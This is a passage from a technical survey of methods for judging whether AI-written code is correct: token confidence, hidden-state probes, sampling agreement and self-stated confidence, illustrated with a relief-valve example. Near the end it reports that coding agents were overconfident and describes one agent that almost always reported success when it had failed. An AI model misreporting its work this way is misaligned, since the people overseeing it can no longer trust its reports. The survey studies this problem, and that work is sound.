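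A team that accepted only the most confident tenth of programs from either of these two models would have accepted none that passed. CodeLlama's most confident quarter, 285 programs, also contained none that passed, while a random choice of 285 would have included about 19. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't report what these failures had in common. Repetitive or badly formatted output could produce the same pattern, and the simplest test would catch that, so the reversal may not carry over to subtle bugs. The small gaps on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where most models passed more often than they failed, are probably a better guide to subtle bugs.

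### Attempts to repair the score

Rescaling made the scores better calibrated, but they were still uninformative. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of mean token probability from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score was only about 0.001, hardly better than always predicting the base rate. The highest skill score Rathnasuriya and Yang found after any rescaling was 0.041, in line with the near-zero skill that Spiess and colleagues often found in older models.

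They also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised OpenCoder's mean token probability on failed MBPP+ programs from 0.869 to 0.922, while its AUROC stayed near 0.5. DeepSeek-Coder also became more certain of its failures, but its AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565. A model can therefore become more certain of wrong programs whether or not its token probabilities get better at ranking correct programs above wrong ones, and a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next.

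Repeated sampling was more useful. With up to 50 attempts per problem, the models solved many problems they had first failed. CodeLlama still failed about 90 of the 378 MBPP+ problems, and the other three models failed 45 to 57 each. However, someone still has to identify the correct program among the attempts, which the confidence score was meant to do.

The last remedy was a prompt telling the model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". OpenCoder, asked to test whether a number is a difference of two squares, wrote a test for a sum of two squares instead of declining. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same tendency in the other models but give no abstention rates, so their evidence is weaker than that from Moon's experiments with stated thresholds.

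The paper concludes that these signals are insufficient on their own. It also notes that its results cover only single Python functions, that the tests may miss errors, and that larger proprietary models or agents with tools could behave differently.

### Finding the wrong lines

Localized uncertainty gives each line or token its own probability of being wrong. This helps a reviewer decide where to look, which a score for the whole program doesn't do. Labels for individual lines or tokens are hard to get because a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where.

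Gros and Devanbu used repairs to label which tokens and lines of generated code were wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote solutions to problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, which consists of functions from real GitHub projects. When a solution failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to make it pass with as few changes as possible. They could use details of the failing tests and, where one existed, a reference solution. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed. They labelled a token wrong if the repair changed it or inserted something just before it, and a line wrong if it contained a wrong token. If both models failed, the researchers compared the program with the reference solution, or discarded it if there was none.

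They then tried four ways to predict the labels. The first used the lowest token probability in each line. The second generated five more solutions and measured how much of the line reappeared in them. The third asked the model that wrote the code to state its confidence in each line. The fourth used probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states. The probes used the hidden states of a Qwen model, with either 0.5 or 7 billion parameters, that read the finished code, so the method could be applied to GPT-4o without access to its internals. The table gives their results for lines, with skill scores after Platt scaling.

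| Method | GPT-4o, AUROC | GPT-4o, skill | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, AUROC | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with five samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5B reader | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Probe, 7B reader | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Token probability was the weakest method by a wide margin. The probes succeeded even though a 0.5-billion-parameter model could solve few of these problems itself. But each probe in the table had trained on other problems from the same four benchmarks. When Gros and Devanbu held out one benchmark from training, the probes' best skill for GPT-4o's code on RepoCod, the most realistic set, was 0.08. Agreement with five samples reached 0.19 on RepoCod, and only its rescaling was fitted to labelled examples.

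The labels also don't always isolate small, local errors. On HumanEval+, the repair models changed about 7 of GPT-4o's tokens on average, but on LiveCodeBench they changed 97, or 46% of the program. A predictor could do well on such labels by detecting that a whole program is wrong. Pooling the benchmarks helps it further, because GPT-4o solved 85% of HumanEval+ but only 24% of RepoCod, so identifying which benchmark a line came from helps predict its label.

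Other work suggests that pinpointing a fault is harder than detecting one. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examined models that write by revising partly masked text instead of going from left to right. It tested whether the wrong tokens in deliberately corrupted programs had the lowest confidence. In Dream-7B, confidence in wrong tokens averaged 0.578 lower than in correct ones, yet the least confident token was a wrong one in only 9.4% of programs. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* likewise found line-level prediction much harder than judging whole programs. When a program was already known to be wrong, however, the three most suspicious lines included the fault in 81% of cases in the best setting. Such a ranking seems most useful for deciding where to start reading after a test has failed.

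### What probes can read

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer of its computation. In a basic probe, researchers run the model on programs with known labels, save the hidden state h at a chosen position, and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h. A simpler variant averages the hidden states of correct programs, subtracts the average for incorrect ones, and scores a new program by how far its hidden state extends along the resulting direction. Once fitted, either method adds very little computation.

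There is good evidence that hidden states can contain information missing from the output probabilities. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared probes with the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether its program is correct. It tested Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, both larger and newer than the models above, on programming-contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. When probes were trained and tested on the same language, their AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.878, compared with 0.759 for the "Yes" probability. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding values were 0.859 and 0.696.

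Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that in many middle and later layers of two of their models, the hidden states of failing programs were spread over more directions than those of passing ones. This difference appeared even though output confidence often didn't separate the two groups. They treat the finding as exploratory and did not build a score from it.

This advantage does not always hold. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, trained probes on six diffusion models, which write by the same masked revision as Dream-7B. The probes could distinguish passing from failing programs, but not consistently better than the models' own confidence could. Pushing the hidden states in the "correct" direction during generation did not reliably improve the code.

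### Hard problems and wrong programs

Much of what a probe detects may be the difficulty of the problem. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed the hidden state of Qwen3-4B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not have been detecting a bug in the code. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, the probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842.

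A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. Every program for the easy problem gets a score of 0.9, and every program for the hard one gets 0.1. Of the 100 ways to pair a correct program with an incorrect one, the score orders 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and it ties the other 18. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, and it is also perfectly calibrated.

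Campos and colleagues therefore computed AUROC within problems, comparing only programs written for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.886 overall to 0.553 within problems, and a probe that used only the prompt did as well overall (0.891). For gpt-oss-20b, the within-problem AUROC was 0.772, so that model's hidden states did contain information about the particular program. This figure fell to 0.609 when the probe was applied to a new programming language.

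A score that mostly measures difficulty can still help an engineer decide which requirements need the closest review, but it is of little use for choosing between two versions of a function. If a model wrote one relief-valve function that resets the count and another that adds up the time, a score based on the prompt would be the same for both.

### Transfer to new tasks

Teams usually apply probes to work that differs from the labelled programs the probes were trained on. Campos and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance by training probes on one programming language or benchmark and testing them on another. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests. "Yes" is the probability the model gives that answer when judging its own program.

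| Model and score | Same language | New language | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20b, "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.721 |

The probe's lead shrank or disappeared in a new language. When transferred from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the probe did worse than a score that needed almost no fitting. In the opposite direction, it matched the "Yes" probability for Qwen3-Coder and did worse than it for gpt-oss-20b.

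They also tried to make probes more robust by finding the part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer. The method runs the model on two programs, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the second run now gives the first run's verdict. Training finds six directions in the hidden state for which this works. In a new language, a probe restricted to those directions predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe. The method brought no significant gain for gpt-oss-20b, or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

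In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper drop. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had the direction method pick the correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25%. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% with training data from the same benchmark, 35% with data from MBPP+, and 22% with tasks a language model had invented. On HumanEval the loss was smaller, from 50% to 43% with MBPP+ and 42% with the invented tasks.

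They also tested inserting bugs into correct programs as an easy way to get labels. A direction trained on such pairs from BigCodeBench separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time. But when used to pick the correct program from four real candidates on the same benchmark, it was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction trained on the models' actual failures. Part of the loss came from choosing the wrong layer, but even the best layer reached only 36.8%. A program with one altered operator is apparently a poor substitute for a wrong program written by a model. A team that wants a probe for interlock code would therefore need labelled failures from its own model on similar code.

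### Larger models and coding agents

Results for larger models are scarce. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, is among the largest models whose hidden states researchers have probed for code correctness. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied it and another open model, Laguna-XS.2, on real repositories. The study used 22,714 runs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with a typical run taking 52 steps of reading, editing and testing. Probes predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna, whether the current code would pass the benchmark's tests. When probes for full or partial correctness were applied to the other benchmark without retraining, their AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09, a much smaller drop than for single functions.

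Probes could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the code would pass 25 steps later, with an AUROC for Laguna of about 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro.

These figures need careful interpretation because the agents ran tests as they worked. A hidden state may reflect a test result that the model has just read, in which case the probe adds little to the test. Silva and colleagues did not compare the probes with output confidence or measure how well they rank attempts at the same task, so task difficulty could explain part of this result too. They also stress that a probe can find information in a hidden state that the agent never uses. An agent may therefore submit a broken patch that a probe would have flagged. This is a reason to run a probe alongside the agent if the probe proves accurate on the team's own code.

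## Confidence from agreement among several outputs

If a model is asked for the same program ten times at a temperature above zero, it will usually write different code each time. An engineer has some reason to trust the programs if they all behave alike, but some are probably wrong if they don't. Measuring agreement requires no token probabilities or hidden states, so it works with any commercial model, but the extra outputs cost money.

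### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 for answers in ordinary language. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c,

H = −Σ_c P(c) × ln P(c)

Suppose a model answers "Who invented the safety valve?" ten times. Six answers name Denis Papin, three name James Watt and one names Thomas Savery. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be zero if all ten named the same person and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten named different people. The six answers that name Papin may all be worded differently, and would count as six different answers without the grouping step. Because answers are grouped by meaning, a choice among 40 possible variable names raises a program's token entropy but not its semantic entropy.

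P(c) can also be calculated by adding up the probabilities the model gave the answers instead of counting them. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested both methods with seven open models on LiveCodeBench and found that the two methods' correlations with correctness differed by less than 0.01. Counting seems good enough, and it still works when a service withholds token probabilities.

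For ordinary language, a classifier usually groups the answers. It decides whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a group if each implies the other. Such classifiers miss differences that matter in code. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions that find the largest and the smallest number in a list. Their texts are almost identical, but one has `>` where the other has `<`. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard classifier, applied to sets of eleven programs, put all eleven in one group for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks. Its AUROC on Python was mostly between 0.50 and 0.53.

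### Grouping programs by what they do

For code, a better test of sameness is to run every program on the same inputs and group together those whose outputs match on every input.

Suppose a model writes ten functions for the relief valve. Seven reset the count at any dip, and three add up the time above 8 bar over the last second. The table shows what they do on three pressure traces.

| Pressure trace | Seven functions that reset | Three functions that add up |
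|---|---|---|
| 9 bar for 300 ms | Open at 200 ms | Open at 200 ms |
| 9 bar for 100 ms, then 7 bar | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| 9 bar for 150 ms, 7 bar for 50 ms, 9 bar for 100 ms | Stay closed | Open at 250 ms |

On the first two traces alone, all ten functions form one group and the entropy is zero. The third trace, with its single dip below 8 bar, splits them seven to three and raises the entropy to 0.61. The engineer can then be asked whether the valve should be open at the end of this trace.

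Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, group programs by symbolic execution, which runs them on symbols instead of numbers so that a solver can look for an input on which they differ. In principle, this could find the dip even if no one thought to test for it. A solver can also compare formal specifications without running any code. However, Wei and colleagues found that symbolic grouping predicted correctness much less well than running the programs on test inputs. The tool often reached its 30-second limit and then counted the programs as equivalent. It also explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length, unless someone had written rules to exclude them.

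### What disagreement proves

Let f(x) be the only correct output for input x, and let A and B be two programs that a model wrote independently for the same task. If A(x) and B(x) differ, they cannot both equal f(x), so at least one program is wrong on x. The chance that A and B differ is therefore no greater than the chance that A is wrong plus the chance that B is wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so those two chances are equal:

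D ≤ 2 × err, and therefore err ≥ D/2

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*) gives the bound err ≥ D/2, where D is the chance that two random programs differ on a random input and err is the chance that one random program is wrong on a random input. A disagreement rate of 0.3 therefore means an error rate of at least 0.15. A disagreement rate of 0 gives only err ≥ 0, which is true of any error rate.

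On the trace with the dip, two random relief-valve functions differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error rate on that trace is at least half that, or 0.21. The actual rate is 0.7, because the engineer meant the total. Counting groups gives a tighter bound here. At most one group can be right on a given input, so the error rate is at least one minus the share of the largest group, or 0.3. Neither bound shows which group is right, and a majority vote would choose the seven wrong functions.

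Observing no disagreement is weak evidence even about D. If 299 independent trials, each with two new programs and a new input, show no difference, D is at most 1% with 95% confidence. That takes 598 programs, and the error rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### How much disagreement detects

Valentin and colleagues tested whether agreement among a model's programs is a good sign that they are correct. They used 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, all since superseded. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 164 HumanEval tasks and 426 MBPP tasks. The researchers ran random pairs of these programs on 1,000 inputs per task, made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. They measured the real error rate by comparing the programs with the benchmarks' reference solutions.

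Averaged over the models, programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the model made some error. Where the programs agreed, the average error rate was 0.19 instead of the usual 0.30 on MBPP, and 0.05 instead of 0.11 on HumanEval. So agreement was, on average, a sign of fewer errors, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often they were wrong, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

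The paper reports no false positives, but this follows from the theorem, not from the experiments. A program counts as wrong if it differs from the reference on any input, even an altered one that the task description may not cover. The detection rates also apply to tasks rather than individual programs, so a detection means that some of the ten programs are wrong but does not identify which.

Sampling more programs detects more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. The cost of running the whole benchmark rose from $9 with ten programs per task to $44 with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a larger effect, from 54% to 81%, at almost no extra cost. However,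 the bound applies only to programs written at the temperature used for sampling. A team that samples at 1.0 but ships a program written at 0 learns something about the task but has no proven bound on the error rate of the program it ships.

### When every sample is wrong in the same way

If all ten relief-valve functions reset at a dip, they agree on every trace and the entropy is zero, even though all ten are wrong. Ren and colleagues found a real case in HumanEval. The task asks for the even digits between two integers, but its first example, in which 2 and 8 give 2, 4, 6 and 8, is also consistent with returning even integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently wrote programs that return even integers, including 10 and 12. The uncertainty score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none of the programs passed.

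Valentin and colleagues' results for individual models suggest that such cases were common for some of the stronger models. All figures in the table are for HumanEval.

| Model | Average error rate | Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | Average error rate where programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.214 | 92% | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o | 0.093 | 70% | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.072 | 75% | 0.018 |
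| Claude 4 Opus | 0.063 | 30% | 0.060 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.061 | 28% | 0.053 |

Agreement among ten programs barely changed the expected error rate for Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate, but its errors were much easier to detect, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The two Claude models' outputs may have varied less from sample to sample. The paper also acknowledges that some "errors" could be sensible readings of an ambiguous task that differ from the reference solution's. A model that always chose the same sensible reading would then show full agreement and a high error rate, as with the relief valve. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and comparable figures for current models would be more useful than any average over older ones.

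### Agreement with the model's own plans and tests

*Code Is More Than Text* measures agreement between a program and other things the same model writes, and combines it with token probabilities. Its token signal averages the five highest token entropies in a program. For its pseudo-code signal, the model writes ten step-by-step plans in plain English, and software measures how much their wording overlaps. Its behavioural signal is the share of ten model-written tests that the program passes. The combined score weights the token signal at 0.2 and the other two at 0.4 each.

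The study tested five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of 1,000 contest problems. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.776. The best method taken from work on ordinary text reached 0.696, which appears to be an average over the best such method for each model. These methods mostly compared the text of ten sampled programs.

Most of the gain came from the tests. The tests alone average 0.752 across the published results for the five models. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests from the combined score lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing the plans lowered it only to 0.739 and removing token entropy only to 0.746. The tests were also fairly quick. With Qwen3-14B on HumanEval, the behavioural signal took 3.1 seconds per problem, compared with 6.6 for the plans and 7.1 for comparing the text of sampled programs. However,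 a model's own tests can repeat its misreading of the requirement, as in the relief-valve example.

With Qwen3-14B, entropy measured only on comment tokens had an AUROC of 0.375, so the model was, if anything, less certain of its comments when the program was correct. A reviewer shouldn't take a confident explanation as a sign of correct code.

### Judged, graded and pooled agreement

Three other methods also compare several programs, but they change how they compare them or where the programs come from. Their results are not directly comparable because the benchmarks and correctness labels differ.

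| | Programs per task | Comparison | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | 11 from one model | A language model judges whether two programs are equivalent | AUROC 0.83–0.86 (Python), 0.63–0.70 (Java), 0.67–0.84 (SQL) | GPT-4o on Python: $0.004 for one program, $0.038–0.046 for the rest |
| Ren and colleagues | 100 from one model | Share of up to 20 inputs on which results match | AUROC 0.54–0.92 | 93% of running time spent writing programs, under 1% running them |
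| Wei and colleagues | 12, six from each of two models | Outputs must match on all generated tests | Correlation with correctness −0.66 to −0.74 | As many programs as with one model, but a second model to run |

Bouchard and colleagues compare programs without running them, so their method can be used when code depends on a private database or on hardware. They tested two GPT-4o models and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,711 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which programs behave alike and group them. When they checked a sample of these groups by running the programs, 93 to 97% of the groups contained only programs with matching results. The judge more often made the opposite mistake of separating programs that behave alike. It did this to 10 to 18% of Python programs and up to 45% of correct SQL queries, although the SQL figure is an upper bound. The judge's decision to separate two programs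 therefore doesn't prove that they behave differently, as different results from running them would.

The scores also vary in how well they work as probabilities. The paper's Brier scores and pass rates imply that functional entropy, without rescaling, had a skill of about 0.38 for GPT-4o on Python. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91% of the same tasks, skill was about −0.3, so always predicting the base rate would have scored better. On Java, skill was near or below zero for all five models. Teams on a budget could use five samples instead of ten, which usually lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

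Ren and colleagues allow for partial agreement. If two programs give the same result on 18 of 20 inputs, their similarity is 0.9. Code-MUE puts the similarities among all N programs into a matrix, divides it by N and finds the eigenvalues λ_k, which add up to 1. The uncertainty score is

U = −Σ_k λ_k × ln λ_k / ln N

If every pair of programs matches on all inputs or on none, the eigenvalues are the shares of the groups, and U is semantic entropy divided by its maximum. Partial agreement lowers U. This is appropriate when programs differ only on unimportant inputs, but safety faults may also appear on very few inputs. Suppose that only one of 20 traces contains the dip that separates the seven relief-valve functions from the other three. Strict grouping then gives an uncertainty of 0.27 on the same scale, while Code-MUE gives 0.04.

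Code-MUE beat four simpler methods in 26 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The eight models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. However, its AUROC uses an unusual criterion that counts a task as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, even if the other 99 fail. This makes it a poor guide to whether an engineer can trust the one program in use. Reducing the samples from 100 to 25 cut the running time by about 60% and lowered AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.765 in the paper's sensitivity test, but five samples gave 0.635.

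Semantic entropy and U each give one value per task, so neither can rank two programs written for the same requirement. The similarities between programs can be used to rank them, because a program that resembles many others is more likely to be correct. When Ren and colleagues chose the most central program in the similarity matrix, it was often correct on more than 80% of the tasks where at least one program was correct.

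### Do different models make independent errors?

Pooling programs from different models should help if the models make different mistakes. Wei and colleagues show that the entropy of an evenly pooled set is the average entropy within each model plus a term for how much the models differ. In their example, three programs by Qwen3-8B share one fault and two by GLM4-9B share another, so the pooled entropy is above zero even though each model's own entropy is zero.

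They measured how often this happens on easy LiveCodeBench problems, taking six programs per problem and keeping the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the figure was 6%. This is good evidence that the two models' errors often differ, but it probably overstates how independent they are, because the pooled set includes problems that one model solved and the other failed, where five matching wrong programs are impossible. The paper doesn't report how often the models share a fault when both are wrong, which would be a fairer measure.

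The gains in predicting correctness were also uneven. Pooling gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave a correlation of −0.71 with correctness, stronger than either model alone (−0.60 and −0.67). Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B improved the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone also had −0.74. Adding the smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B did not improve the correlation.

Pooling made a larger difference in deciding which answers to accept. When the threshold let through 5% of wrong answers, it let through 40% of right answers with gpt-oss-20B alone and 60% with the pooled set.

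A pair of small models can also reduce computation by handling the tasks on which their programs agree. Wei and colleagues sent a task to Qwen3-Coder-485B only if the smaller models' programs disagreed too much or failed too many of the public tests. This cut computation by 65% and solved 86.1% of tasks, compared with 87.7% for a strong method that always used the large model.

Agreement between models is much less trustworthy when the models share errors. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of tasks, their errors are independent, and two wrong programs match one time in ten. When the models agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from requirements that both misread in the same way, and the rest are still independent. Each model is still right on 70% of tasks, but when they agree, they are right only 79% of the time.

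Ambiguous requirements seem likely to cause shared errors, since every model is given the same sentence. A second model might well interpret the 200 ms as uninterrupted too. Pooling is more promising for catching logic errors, such as a wrong loop bound, where two models have no common reason to make the same mistake.

### Inputs, side effects and harmless differences

Agreement also misleads when the inputs never trigger the fault. Code-MUE fills half of its inputs with extreme values such as zero, −1, very large numbers and empty lists. These help find crashes, but no single number can separate the two kinds of relief-valve function, because each call depends on earlier readings. The comparison needs whole pressure traces, and a generator that varies only the height and length of one pulse will never produce a dip. Someone who knows the tank has a piston pump would think to test pulsing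 pressure, so engineers should probably supply some of the inputs themselves.

Some programs are unsafe or slow to run. The relief-valve function moves a real valve when it calls `set_relief_valve`, so a comparison has to replace that call with one that only records the command. It also has to reset the counter before each trace, or the result of one trace will affect the next. Slow programs can time out. For a task about counting numbers that start or end with 1, Ren and colleagues saw a model write a correct program that checks every number in turn and exceeds the five-second limit on large inputs. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement, so this program's score showed high uncertainty. This is cautious for control software, where a late answer can be a failure, but it means high uncertainty doesn't always indicate wrong logic.

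Finally, two correct programs can give different outputs. The proof that disagreement implies error assumes one correct output per input, but many requirements allow several. The relief-valve sentence doesn't specify what to do if the sensor returns no reading, so one function might open the valve and another might hold its last position, and neither would contradict the requirement. An engineer would still want to know about that difference because it exposes a gap in the requirement. Other differences, such as the last digit of a decimal or the order of a list whose order doesn't matter, are only noise.

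For numerical outputs, comparing within a tolerance removes much of this noise. However, if the requirement allows the valve to open up to 10 ms early or late, two correct functions can open it up to 20 ms apart, and only a larger gap proves that one is wrong. With a tolerance, the groups can also depend on which function the software compares first. If the tolerance is 10 ms, functions that open the valve at 200 and 210 ms match, and so do those that open it at 210 and 220 ms, but those that open it at 200 and 220 ms do not.

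## Confidence the model states about its own work

An engineer can also ask a model how sure it is. This works with any commercial service and costs far less than sampling ten programs, but the answer depends on the model, when it answers, and how the question is worded.

### Four kinds of stated confidence

A stated percentage is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "85% likely to be correct". Models tend to write the same few high numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small open models, when asked how sure they were of their answers to mathematics problems, gave fewer than 5% of the answers a score below 0.5.

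The second kind is the probability the model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether its output is correct. Campos and colleagues compared this score with probes. It can take any value between 0 and 1, but computing it requires access to token probabilities.

A judge is a separate model, or a fresh run of the same one, that reads the requirement and the finished output. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), for example, prompts a judge for a verdict on a patch and a probability that the patch resolves the issue. That judge also gets the maintainers' patch and tests, which don't exist for new work.

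A forecast made before any work starts can only reflect how hard the task looks. It can help a team decide which tasks to give a model, but not which of two finished patches to accept.

### Forecasts and reviews of 100 coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of success made before, during and after the work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. A fresh run of the same model, which could read the repository but not run code or tests, then estimated the probability of success. The skill scores in the table are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and success rates.

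| Model (tasks solved) | When and how asked | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.8 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | −3.5 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | −2.8 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | −2.0 |
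| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | −0.7 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.8 |
| | After, told to find bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

Every set of estimates was far too high on average, and none had positive skill. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3.

For all three models, the forecast made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review after it, even though the reviewer could see the patch. The evidence is weak because the 95% intervals for AUROC overlap. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecast and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The three comparisons also use the same tasks, so they aren't independent.

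Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For a task to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model forecast a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting without outside documentation. The reviewer's estimate after seeing a tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

The models became less confident as they worked, but their confidence barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when an agent had completed a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Average confidence on tasks that ended in success stayed within 5 percentage points of that on tasks that ended in failure. Claude's confidence even fell slightly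 more on the tasks it solved. A rule that stopped work when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful and failed attempts about equally often. Gemini was a partial exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found by contrast that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. All the models they tested were overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Claude models. It seems unsafe to assume that a model's confidence will change in any particular direction as it works.

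One possible cause of the overconfidence is the feedback coding agents get. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that operated business software by writing code and almost always reported success. A wrong field name produced an error message, but a violation of company policy didn't, so the agent had little sign that anything was wrong. The relief-valve function would also show little sign of a problem, since it compiles, runs and opens the valve at 9 bar.

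### What a bug-hunting prompt adds

The ordinary review prompt asks how likely the patch is to be correct. The bug-hunting prompt tells the reviewer to look for edge cases, failures and gaps before giving a number. In one task, the patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches from its database. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch, which failed, an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

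Over all tasks, the prompt cut the share of failed patches with an estimate of 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%. That alone doesn't show that the prompt helps the reviewer find more faults, because when only a quarter of patches work, any instruction that makes the reviewer more pessimistic will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore separately measured how much the prompt lowered estimates for working and failing patches. If the prompt adds information, estimates should fall more for failing patches than for working ones.

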